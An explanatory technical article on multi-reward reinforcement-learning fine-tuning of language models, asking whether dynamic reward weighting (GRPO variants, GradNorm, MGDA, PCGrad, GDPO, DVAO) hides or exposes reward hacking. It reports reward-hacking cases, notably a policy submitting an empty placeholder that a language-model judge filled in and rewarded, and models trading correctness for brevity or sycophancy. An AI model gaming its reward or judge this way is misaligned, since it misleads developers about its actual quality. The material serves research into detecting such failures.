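# Do dynamic reward weighting schemes conceal reward hacking or help expose it?

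## Several rewards, one training signal, and two kinds of reward hacking

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it, and much of that fine-tuning is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the score the "reward" and the model being trained the "policy."

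One score rarely captures everything a developer wants. An answer to a maths problem, for example, should be correct, reasonably short and end in a form that software can read. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong, lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things its reward signals have to cover. It also says that the signals' "relative weighting" shapes the finished model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats several objectives as the default for general-purpose models. It gives the example of Kimi k1.5, whose training combined checkable answers, a learned reward model and a length reward with an explicit weight.

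Each of these separate scores is a reward term. Developers can set each term's weight, meaning how much it counts, by hand and keep it fixed. They can also use dynamic reward weighting, which is any rule that changes the weights during training without a human decision. Some researchers present such rules as a remedy for reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing what its designers wanted, while others present them as part of the problem. A separate question is whether changing the weights makes a hack harder or easier to notice.

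### From scores to an update

Much of the research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that came out of work on the maths model DeepSeekMath. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for the algorithm in the open-source training library TRL, sets out the loop. The model samples several answers to the same prompt, and these form a rollout group. Every reward function scores every answer. The trainer then adds up each answer's scores, multiplying each by a weight if the developer has set one. For answer i with n reward terms, the total is

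Rᵢ = w₁r₁ᵢ + w₂r₂ᵢ + … + wₙrₙᵢ

Next comes the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an answer scored than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

The mean and standard deviation are both calculated over the group. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and advantages further from zero have a stronger effect. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the model. Developers can add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, though TRL leaves it off by default.

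Take four answers to one maths problem, with a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.5 on brevity.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.45 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +1.34 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.34 |

The mean total is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.56. The update pushes hardest towards B and away from D. Answer C is as wrong as D, but because it is short, it receives only a third of the penalty.

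Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies each raw score by its weight divided by std(R), which in this group is 1.79 for correctness and 0.89 for brevity. This multiplier is the term's effective weight, meaning the weight on a raw reward term after all normalising and weighting. It can differ a good deal from the nominal weight set in the configuration file. If the problem is harder, so that all four answers are wrong, and two of them are short, the totals are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The standard deviation is then 0.25, brevity's effective weight rises to 2, and the short answers get an advantage of +1. If brevity's nominal weight is cut from 0.5 to 0.1, the totals fall to 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, but the standard deviation also falls, to 0.05, so the short answers still get +1. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a reason why no single small weight is safe,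 because the normalisation cancels the side task's weight on prompts where no sampled answer succeeds at the main task.

Plain GRPO divides all reward terms in a group by the same number, so correctness has twice the multiplier of brevity in every group. Per-term normalisation divides each term by its own spread within the group before adding the terms together, so the ratio varies between groups. This makes it a form of dynamic reward weighting, even when the weights in the configuration file never change.

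### Why developers hand the weights to a rule

The most obvious problem with fixed weights is that rewards can have different scales. In a tool-use task used for training in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the format reward was either 0 or 1, while the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. A term's influence depends on how much it varies between answers. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when terms are uncorrelated and groups are large, a term's correlation with the GRPO advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For the paper's two simulated rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the formula gives correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98, so two terms with equal nominal weights can differ about fivefold in influence.

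A developer could rescale the reward terms by hand, but some would still be easier to satisfy than others. Liu and colleagues trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within roughly 100 steps, and correctness dipped while the length reward was rising. On a 7-billion-parameter model, they lowered the length weight while holding the correctness weight at 1. Under GRPO, lowering it to 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on the AIME competition problems by less than half a percentage point. That share clearly rose only at 0.25, so the weight had little effect until it fell below a threshold that was not known in advance.

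The threshold also varies between models. Li and colleagues added a deliberately faulty reward for any negative final answer, though only about 5% of their problems have one. They gave it a weight of 0.1, against 0.9 for correctness, and measured pass@4, the chance that at least one of four sampled answers is right. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.616, close to the 0.634 it reached when trained on correctness alone. The 1.7-billion-parameter version fell to 0.040, from 0.481. Other weights from 0.1 to 0.5 also failed on the smaller model, and the lower ones only delayed the collapse. A weight of 0.1 was not always safe for the larger model either, which scored 0.213 when the extra reward was for brevity.

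The model also improves on different reward terms at different speeds. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, found that some objectives level off early yet keep receiving the same share of the update, and they argue for redirecting effort to those that can still improve. They also note that fixed weights cannot reach every efficient trade-off between objectives, because some trade-offs do not maximize any fixed weighted sum. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, point out that a saturated term, one on which nearly all answers now score the same, can keep substantial influence as long as scores still vary a little within groups.

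*What to Edit Next* (2026) uses automatic weights in an applied system, a model that suggests follow-up edits to an image. The model learns from five reward terms, and the weights on length and diversity adjust automatically during training. The developers capped the diversity weight because too high a weight made the model invent unrelated objects to make its suggestions differ.

Weights do not always matter this much. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) compares four hand-set weightings of six reward terms for a system that writes reports of rare-disease cases. The average scores differed by about one point, ranging from 70.65 to 71.68. Dropping the reward for identifying the source publication lowered the average to 69.83, so the choice of terms mattered more than their weights on that task. The trouble seems to come when one term is much easier to earn than another and the two conflict.

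### Two things people call reward hacking

The usual definition of reward hacking starts from a gap between what designers want and what they measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) uses r\* for the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and r̃ for the proxy used in training. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts the model towards outputs that score highly on r̃ while r\* gets worse. The survey links this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for minimising visible clutter and may put things in the wrong cabinets.

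With several reward terms, the proxy is the whole weighted sum, and it can go wrong in two quite different ways.

In the kind of reward hacking called neglect of a measured goal, one reward term rises while another term in the same sum falls. For example, Li and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the plain average of a correctness reward and a reward for answers under 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21, a model trained on correctness alone reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. The model trained on both rewards wrote eight tokens containing a boxed 1. Its answers across the test problems averaged nine tokens, and its pass@4 was 0.138, about the same as before training. Both length and correctness were measured accurately, so the failure would have been visible in the correctness curve.

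Exploitation of a flawed measure is reward hacking in which a term's score rises but the quality it stands for does not. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports a case from training a model to propose scientific ideas. The judge, also a language model, was given the real paper's abstract and rewarded proposals that matched it. The model learned to submit an empty template with a placeholder where the idea should have been. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract, found that it matched, and awarded full marks. Average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data), then climbed to nearly 1 by the eleventh, which would look like a breakthrough on a chart. The researchers found the problem by reading samples that had received full reward.

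Papers use "reward hacking" both for exploiting a flawed reward and for neglecting some rewards in favour of others, sometimes on the same page. Ichihara and colleagues open with the standard definition, a model overfitting to a misspecified reward, and then apply the phrase to GRPO's tendency to optimise one objective at the expense of the others, as when a translation model gains readability but loses accuracy. Liu and colleagues likewise say "reward hacking" when a model maximises an easy reward in place of a harder one. Li and colleagues are more careful. They coin "multi-reward hacking" for failures caused by combining rewards, and stress that these occur with sound rewards as well as flawed ones. A rule that stops one reward from dominating another is a plausible remedy for neglect, but it has no obvious bearing on a judge that can give an empty page full marks. Much of the disagreement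 about dynamic weighting comes from treating evidence about neglect as evidence about exploitation.

Whether neglect is a hack depends on what the designer wanted. Someone who values brevity above correctness has no complaint about the eight-token answer. Li and colleagues formalize this in a simplified model with two strategies. One takes the easy reward, which is certain, and the other attempts the main task, which succeeds with probability ρ. If the designer's true priorities are w_P for the main task and w_A for the side task, and we ignore answers that earn both rewards, taking the easy reward counts as hacking only when ρ·w_P is greater than w_A. With priorities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is a hack on a problem that the model would solve half the time, because 0.45 is greater than 0.1. On a problem that it would solve one time in ten, 0.09 is less than 0.1, so the short guess is the better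 choice given the designer's priorities.

Both failures can occur at once. The update OpenAI described added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. That is a weighting problem, but the new measure was also flawed, because user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers over good ones. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, the company released the update. It began withdrawing it within days.

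### Concealing a hack and causing one

Determining whether dynamic weighting conceals reward hacking requires comparing it with fixed weighting, using the same logs for both. By default, TRL logs the mean and standard deviation of each reward term, the mean and standard deviation of the weighted total, and the share of samples whose group shows no variation in reward. A team can record these under either fixed or dynamic weights. A weighting scheme conceals a hack if the hack appears in these logs later or less clearly than it would under fixed weights, and exposes it if the hack appears earlier or more clearly.

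Reward hacking can go unnoticed even with fixed weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system whose developers were tuning its written instructions, without any reward weights. A revision that copied the vocabulary an AI judge favoured raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision at finding defects did not change. The judge's score alone hid this lack of improvement. A weighting scheme should therefore be judged only by how much it increases or reduces the concealment that would occur without it.

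How visible a weighting scheme makes a hack is also separate from whether it causes or prevents the hack. Suppose that under fixed weights a model starts gaming a judge at step 100, and this is obvious from the logs by step 120. Under a dynamic rule, the gaming starts at step 400 and becomes obvious at step 600. The dynamic rule has usefully delayed the hack, but the hack stays hidden for 200 steps instead of 20. Another rule might bring the hack on sooner and make it unmistakable. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know when the hack began, and they can't determine this from the reward terms when a measure is flawed. They need an outside evaluator, a measure of quality that is never used as a reward or to set the weights. In the placeholder case, the researchers who read the samples filled that role.

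## How multi-task learning balances gradients, and what tests of it found

Researchers faced a version of this weighting problem in multi-task learning years before developers fine-tuned language models on several rewards. In multi-task learning, one neural network learns several tasks at once, such as labelling the objects in a street photograph and estimating their distances. Each task has its own loss, a number that falls as the network's errors shrink, but the tasks share most of the network's parameters. A task's gradient points in the direction that raises its loss fastest, so moving the shared parameters the opposite way lowers the loss fastest. The gradient's norm, or length, measures how steeply the loss changes in that direction.

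At each training step, the shared parameters move by a weighted sum of the task gradients:

change = learning rate × (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ)

*Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues, 2020), a survey of computer vision methods, describes two problems that can arise with this sum. A gradient much larger than the others dominates the step, and when gradients point in conflicting directions, improving one task makes another worse.

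A task can have a large gradient without being important. In *GradNorm*, Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2018) trained one network on two artificial tasks of the same form, except that one task's outputs were 100 times larger. Because the loss was squared error, that task's loss was roughly 10,000 times larger. With equal weights, the large-output task kept the network from learning the other.

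### GradNorm

GradNorm, the remedy Chen and colleagues proposed, adjusts the weights at every training step. It measures the norm of each task's weighted gradient and takes the mean across tasks. To save computing, it usually does this only for the last layer that the tasks share. It also divides each task's current loss by its loss at the start of training, which shows how much of the original error is left. Dividing that ratio by its average across tasks gives the relative inverse training rate, rᵢ, which is above 1 for tasks that are learning slowly. The target is then

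target norm for task i = mean norm × rᵢ^α

GradNorm adjusts each weight to bring the actual norm closer to its target. It then rescales the weights to sum to the number of tasks, which keeps the balancing from changing the overall learning rate.

The developer chooses α. Suppose one task's loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and another's to 60%. The average is 40%, so the two values of r are 0.5 and 1.5. With α = 0, both tasks get the same target regardless of progress. With α = 1, the slow task's target is three times the fast one's, and with α = 1.5, the value that worked best on photographs of indoor scenes, it is about five times the fast one's.

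On those photographs, GradNorm beat equal weights on every task. Chen and colleagues also trained 100 networks with random fixed weights, and none did as well, although they stopped this comparison at 15,000 of the usual 80,000 steps. They then averaged GradNorm's weights over a whole run and trained a new network with weights fixed at those averages. On one of two network designs, the fixed weights gave slightly lower error than GradNorm's changing weights on two of three tasks. On the other design, the changing weights gave lower error on all three. At least some of the benefit therefore came from finding good weights rather than from changing them during training.

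### MGDA and PCGrad

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses only the current gradients, not past progress. Jean-Antoine Désidéri published it in 2012, and Sener and Koltun's *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted it to large neural networks. MGDA picks the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible.

Unless the shortest combination has zero length, a small enough step along it lowers every task's loss. If its length is zero, no direction improves all the tasks at once, and the algorithm stops. The length is zero at every Pareto-optimal point, where no task can improve without another getting worse, but it is also zero at some points that are not Pareto-optimal.

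PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients") deals with task gradients that point in conflicting directions. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that this conflict does the most damage when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. A step then helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other task more, than the gradients predict. They call the combination of conflict, unequal size and sharp curvature the "tragic triad."

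Their method checks each pair of gradients. If the angle between two gradients is more than 90 degrees, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other:

gᵢ ← gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

It leaves other pairs of gradients unchanged and adds up the results. Yu and colleagues reported an improvement of more than 30 percentage points over earlier approaches in multi-task reinforcement learning.

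### The same two gradients under each rule

Suppose two tasks have perpendicular gradients, one of norm 3 with weight w and the other of norm 1 with weight 1 − w. The weights add up to 1 to make the rules comparable. GradNorm with α = 0 requires equal weighted norms, so 3w = 1 − w, which gives weights of 0.25 for the longer gradient and 0.75 for the shorter one. MGDA minimises the squared length of the weighted sum, 9w² + (1 − w)², which gives weights of 0.1 and 0.9. PCGrad changes nothing, because perpendicular gradients do not conflict.

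| Rule | Weights (long, short) | Weighted norms | Fall in each loss, per unit of a small step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, or PCGrad | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 4.5, 0.5 |
| GradNorm, α = 0 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 | 2.25, 0.75 |
| MGDA | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 |

The last column is each task's own norm multiplied by its weighted norm. Under equal weights, the loss with the long gradient falls nine times as fast as the other. GradNorm reduces this to three times, and MGDA removes the difference. For perpendicular gradients, GradNorm with α = 0 sets weights in inverse proportion to the norms, while MGDA uses the squared norms. MGDA therefore favours the short gradient more strongly, and in this example its update points mostly towards that task.

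When gradients conflict, PCGrad also gives more weight to the shorter one. If the long gradient is (3, 0) and the short one is tilted to (−0.6, 0.8), which still has norm 1, their plain sum is (2.4, 0.8), and a small step along it raises the second task's loss. After projection, the two gradients become (1.92, 1.44) and (0, 0.8). Their sum is (1.92, 2.24), which lowers both losses. This sum equals 1.2 times the original long gradient plus 2.8 times the short one, so PCGrad has in effect reweighted the tasks. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) prove that it always does in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*.

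Kurin and colleagues note that Sener and Koltun's code rescales the gradients before it solves for the weights, so an actual MGDA run might not produce weights of 0.1 and 0.9. MGDA also tends to learn slowly. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) attributes this to MGDA's search for an update near zero, whereas the paper's own method searches near the average gradient.

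### Tests against well-tuned fixed weights

Vandenhende and colleagues compared several of these methods with fixed weights chosen by grid search, which means trying many combinations and keeping the best. On a dataset of indoor scenes with two tasks, GradNorm did best, with average performance 1.45% above that of separate single-task networks, against 0.41% for fixed weights and 0.02% for MGDA. On a second dataset with five tasks, every method did worse than separate networks, but fixed weights lost the least, at 2.86%, against 3.97% for GradNorm and 6.81% for MGDA. The best fixed weights on that dataset weighted edge detection 100 times as heavily as labelling objects. The researchers suggest that GradNorm's rescaling step handles such a large imbalance poorly.

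Two larger studies in 2022 gave stronger evidence against these methods. Kurin and colleagues trained networks on the plain sum of the losses, with every weight at 1, and used standard protections against overfitting, such as stopping training early and randomly switching off parts of the network. They compared this baseline with MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods (not including GradNorm) on overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces, street scenes and Meta-World, a set of reinforcement learning tasks for a simulated robot arm. No method consistently beat the plain sum. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the face data. On 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA each took more than a week.

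In the robot experiment, Kurin and colleagues normalised the rewards to stabilise the baseline. They suspect that Yu and colleagues' plain-sum baseline scored so poorly because it lacked this step. If they are right, PCGrad's original lead is less impressive. But normalising rewards is also a way of balancing them, so the experiment does not show that developers can just add up raw rewards of different sizes.

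In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) searched fixed weights more thoroughly. They trained models to translate from English into two languages at once, and varied French's share of the training examples from 10% to 90%. The results traced a curve of possible trade-offs between the two languages. GradNorm, MGDA, PCGrad and other dynamic methods all produced results on that curve, and none improved on it. In most runs their weights hardly changed, so they behaved much like fixed weights.

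Xin and colleagues attribute the gains reported in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. When they simulated searches over only three learning rates, the choice of rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as repeating a run with a different random seed. An author who tunes the new method more carefully than the baseline can easily find an improvement that isn't real. Published error rates for the face dataset are consistent with this explanation, since those for MGDA alone range from 8.25% to 10.82%.

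The two 2022 studies disagree about equal weights. Kurin and colleagues found them good enough on a street-scene dataset, even though one loss was about ten times as large as the other. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs on the same dataset gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. They trained 54 models to map the trade-offs for a single pair of languages, and they acknowledge that such a search takes too much computing to be practical. A rule that finds decent weights in one run could save a lot of computing, even if it never beats the best fixed weights.

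A later theoretical study, *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023), partly supports the dynamic methods. It analyses linear networks whose tasks share one layer. If the layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, every task can reach its best result at once with any positive weights. If it is narrower, the tasks compete for the layer's capacity, and fixed weights cannot reach some balanced trade-offs, the same limit that Lu and colleagues noted for rewards. In the paper's experiment on real data, specialised methods did find balanced solutions of this kind. The proof covers only simple linear models, so it shows that fixed weights can fail, but not how often they do in large networks.

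In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) accept that well-chosen fixed weights can match or beat the complex methods, and ask what good fixed weights have in common. One shared feature is that they tend to make the tasks' gradients similar in size. GradNorm's goal of balancing gradients therefore seems sound, even if a developer can often achieve it with fixed weights.

### Gradient sizes in language-model training

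Xin and colleagues left reinforcement learning as an open question, and Kurin and colleagues tested it only on robots. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, used GRPO to train three language models: Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. One set of runs mixed programming, the number puzzle Countdown, competition maths from the MATH dataset, and questions about financial tables. Another mixed MATH with two other maths datasets, the harder DeepScaleR and basic arithmetic. They sampled each task with equal probability so that dataset size could not skew the results.

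The gradients differed greatly in size between tasks. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times that for MATH. In the maths runs, the squared norm for arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other datasets, as if arithmetic had a learning rate about 5.7 times higher (the square root of 33).

Wu and colleagues tested whether the tasks with the longest gradients were also improving most, which would have justified the imbalance. They measured each task's learning gain, defined as the average training reward over a window of steps after a given point minus the average over the same number of steps before it. Programming had the longest gradients and among the smallest gains. Arithmetic improved early, but in the second half of training it gained less than the other maths datasets while its gradients remained longer than theirs.

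This can happen partly because a gradient g measures how steep the loss is at the current point, not how much further the loss can fall. In a bowl-shaped loss with curvature c, the remaining drop is ‖g‖²/(2c). If one task has 33 times the squared gradient norm of another and 33 times the curvature, both losses can fall by the same amount.

Wu and colleagues then tried sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger, while guaranteeing each task at least a 10% chance of selection. If the tasks with larger gradients had the most to gain, average accuracy should have risen.

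| Model | Four mixed tasks: equal → by gradient | Three maths tasks: equal → by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 52.37 → 50.46 | 63.33 → 64.20 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 46.62 → 46.12 | 55.60 → 55.20 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 61.97 → 60.48 | 69.67 → 66.00 |

Average accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons. The largest drop on a single maths dataset was on DeepScaleR, where the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 41.4% to 34.2%. Several of the other differences are small. Wu and colleagues claim that gradient size is an unreliable measure of how much a task can still improve, not that sampling by gradient size is always worse.

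They also looked for a simpler explanation of the imbalance but found none. Prompt length did not explain it, since the financial questions had long prompts and large gradients, but arithmetic had the shortest prompts and the largest gradients in its group. Accuracy did not explain it either. The size of the advantages tracked gradient norms fairly well within a task but not between tasks, where equally large advantages could come with very different gradients. Normalising scores may therefore fail to balance training, because it does not put their gradients on a common scale.

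Wu and colleagues show that giving more training to tasks with long gradients does not reliably help, and they call for methods that correct the imbalance. But they did not test whether equalising the gradients would help, and the earlier work on fixed weights is a reason not to assume it would. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) responds to their call with a method that resolves conflicts between tasks separately in each module of a language model.

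In GRPO, a prompt contributes no reward gradient when every answer in its rollout group gets the same score. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) points out that this happens much more often on some tasks than on others. Filtering out these prompts doesn't fix the imbalance, because the remaining batch over-represents the tasks that produce fewer of them. A developer can therefore give tasks equal weights and still train on them very unequally.

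### From losses to reward terms

Wu and colleagues studied separate tasks, each with its own prompts, whereas reward terms all score the same answers. Gradients can conflict in both cases, and researchers have begun to apply multi-task methods to reward terms, as Lu and colleagues did with gradient-based reward weighting.

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, applied PCGrad to the reward terms of a single robot controller. Some terms rewarded the task itself, such as moving forward at the right speed, and others discouraged wasteful or unrealistic movement. When a task reward conflicted with a penalty on, say, motor effort, their method trimmed only the penalty's gradient, a rule that built in a human judgement about which rewards mattered most. They also avoided normalising each term separately,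 because that would have erased the terms' relative sizes. Across 13 simulated tasks, the method beat a standard algorithm by 4.6% on average, and it tended to help more where gradients conflicted more.

GradNorm and MGDA treat each loss as worth reducing, without judging whether it is. This is usually reasonable in supervised learning, where the training data include the right answers, but it can fail even there. In Xin and colleagues' experiment with French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less training data, the dynamic methods settled on nearly equal weights and translated unseen text significantly worse than a model with well-chosen fixed weights. Vandenhende and colleagues suggest that it makes sense to give more weight to difficult tasks when the labels are clean, and less weight to noisy tasks when they are not.

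Because a reward term is only a proxy, slow progress on it is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues ran into a harmless version of this problem when they trained a network on photographs of faces. On two tasks, detecting glasses and judging the direction of the head, the network got stuck always guessing the most common answer, and error stayed at 8.1% and 38.9% under every weighting method they tried. They acknowledge that GradNorm would tend to keep raising the weights on such tasks, and suggest detecting stuck tasks and leaving them out of the calculation.

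The extra weight is mostly wasted when the labels are correct, but it could do harm when the reward is flawed. For example, a judge model might score answers for clarity, and the score might level off because the answers are already as clear as the policy can make them. A rule that gives more weight to objectives that improve slowly would then raise the weight on clarity. The policy can no longer raise its score by writing more clearly, but it may still do so by exploiting the judge's errors, for instance by adding headings or confident phrases that the judge overrates.

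## Which reward term each automatic weighting rule favours

A weighting rule pushes a policy towards a flawed judge only if it raises the weight on that judge's score. Whether it does depends on what the rule measures, which may be how much a term's scores vary, how high they are, how fast they are rising or how large the term's gradient is. The effective weight shows which term each rule favours, and this does not always match the description in the paper that proposed the rule.

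For example, a group of four answers might be scored on two reward terms with equal nominal weight: correctness, which is 0 or 1, and a judge's clarity score, which hardly varies.

| Answer | Correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.80 |
| B | 1 | 0.90 |
| C | 0 | 0.90 |
| D | 0 | 0.80 |

The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 0.05 for clarity, and plain GRPO gives both terms an effective weight of 1.99. A term's influence on the advantage is its effective weight multiplied by its standard deviation, so correctness has ten times the influence of clarity. Answer A, which is right but less clear, therefore gets an advantage of +0.90, and answer C, which is wrong but clearer, gets −0.90.

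In the formulas below, w is a term's nominal weight, σ its standard deviation and μ its mean.

### MO-GRPO and GDPO: dividing by the spread

MO-GRPO (Multi-Objective GRPO), the method of Ichihara and colleagues, uses per-term normalisation:

Aᵢ = Σₖ (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / σₖ

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), from Liu and colleagues, starts the same way. It multiplies each normalised term by its nominal weight, adds the terms together, and then divides every answer's total by the standard deviation across the whole training batch. That last step uses one number, S, for the entire batch, so it does not affect the balance between terms. The effective weights are

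MO-GRPO: 1/σₖ  GDPO: wₖ/(σₖS)

The reward term with the smaller spread in scores gains weight. In the example, correctness gets an effective weight of 2 and clarity gets 20 (leaving out S). Answers A and C now tie at zero, because A gains 1 for being right and loses 1 for scoring 0.05 below average on clarity.

This helps when a term's small spread is only an accident of its scale. Ichihara and colleagues prove that when K terms are uncorrelated and groups are large, every term has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. Their two simulated rewards had correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98 under GRPO, but each would have a correlation of 0.71 under this rule. The ranking of answers also stays the same if a developer multiplies a reward by a positive constant or adds a constant to it, which makes it easier to combine ready-made reward models.

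A small spread can also mean that the answers barely differ. For a pass/fail term that a share p of the group passes, σ = √(p(1 − p)). In a group of 16, the effective weight is 2 when eight answers pass and about 4.1 when either 15 pass or only one does. The rule therefore gives the same weight to a term the model has nearly mastered and one it has barely begun to learn. That term gives the single failing answer an advantage of −3.9 in the first case and the single passing answer +3.9 in the second. If all 16 pass, the term drops out.

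In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) show how per-term normalisation can misrank answers, using a group of four. One reward term picks out a good answer. The other is almost saturated, and its scores vary by only 0.05, which *SAW* treats as noise. Normalisation turns the real difference into an advantage of 1.73 and the noise into one of 1.41. Adding these advantages reverses the order of two answers.

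Liu and colleagues give a different reason for normalising each term. They object that GRPO gives identical advantages to groups with different combinations of rewards, which they call collapse. Suppose two groups each have two answers, scored on two pass/fail rewards. The answers' totals are 0 and 1 in the first group, and 0 and 2 in the second. GRPO turns both pairs into −0.71 and +0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation.) GDPO gives ±0.71 to the first group and ±1.41 to the second, so the second group has a stronger effect on the update.

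GDPO does not recover every lost distinction. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three zero advantage. They say that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages, but at equal weights their own formula also gives zero, because the two rewards are exact opposites with the same spread and their normalised scores cancel. Unequal weights would make the advantages non-zero.

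Another way to reduce collapse is to skip the division by the standard deviation, which makes the pairs ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues tried this on the tool-use task, and none of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs had the correct format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. Both versions keep the same ratio between the two terms' effective weights, so the difference must come from how much each group contributes to the update. A plausible explanation is that ordinary GRPO gives a full-sized update to groups where only the format still varies, while the version without the division gives them a small one.

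Li and colleagues pointed out that under GRPO, a side reward's small nominal weight cancels out when every sampled answer is wrong. GDPO avoids this by applying the weight after normalising. If every answer is wrong, half are short and brevity has a weight of 0.1, each short answer gets +0.1 before GDPO's batch-wide division, compared with +1 under GRPO.

On tool use, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly, compared with 76.3%. These figures are averages over five runs. On the AIME maths problems, GDPO beat GRPO by 2.3 to 6.3 percentage points on three models. Liu and colleagues did not measure hacking separately, though benchmark accuracy would reveal a model that had neglected correctness for brevity. Ichihara and colleagues tested for hacking with a judge that was not used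 in training.

### DVAO: multiplying the spread back in

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, propose almost the opposite adjustment. Their method, Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization, normalises each term separately and then weights it by its share of the total spread:

Aᵢ = Σₖ w̃ₖAₖᵢ, where w̃ₖ = wₖσₖ / Σₗ wₗσₗ

Here Aₖᵢ is answer i's normalised score on term k. Jiang and colleagues describe the rule as giving more weight to terms with a strong learning signal and less to noisy terms that hardly vary. But Aₖᵢ already contains a division by σₖ, so multiplying by σₖ undoes it:

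wₖσₖ × (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / σₖ = wₖ(rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ))

Adding up the terms gives

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / Σₗ wₗσₗ

where R is the ordinary weighted sum of rewards. This is the GRPO formula with a different denominator. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, and DVAO divides by the weighted sum of the terms' standard deviations. Every term's effective weight is wₖ/Σₗ wₗσₗ, so the ratio between any two terms is the ratio of their nominal weights.

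Compared with GDPO, DVAO therefore favours terms with a large spread. It favours no term compared with plain GRPO, and both rank the answers in a group in the same order. In the four-answer example, DVAO gives both terms an effective weight of 1.82, instead of 1.99 under GRPO. Answer A gets +0.82 and answer C gets −0.82.

DVAO changes the size of the update from each group. Jiang and colleagues prove that its advantages are never larger than GRPO's, because the standard deviation of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the standard deviations. The gap is larger when the reward terms agree less. If two terms have the same standard deviation after weighting, DVAO's advantages are 71% as large as GRPO's when the terms are uncorrelated, and 32% as large when their correlation is −0.8. The model therefore learns less from prompts on which the terms conflict.

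When only one reward term varies, DVAO and GRPO give identical advantages. DVAO therefore has the same weakness as GRPO with small side rewards on prompts where every answer is wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also claim that DVAO links the reward terms, because the effect of changing one term's score depends on the answer's overall advantage. The effect is real, since changing one score also changes the group's mean and spread, but the correction in their formula is inversely proportional to the group size and does not alter the ranking either.

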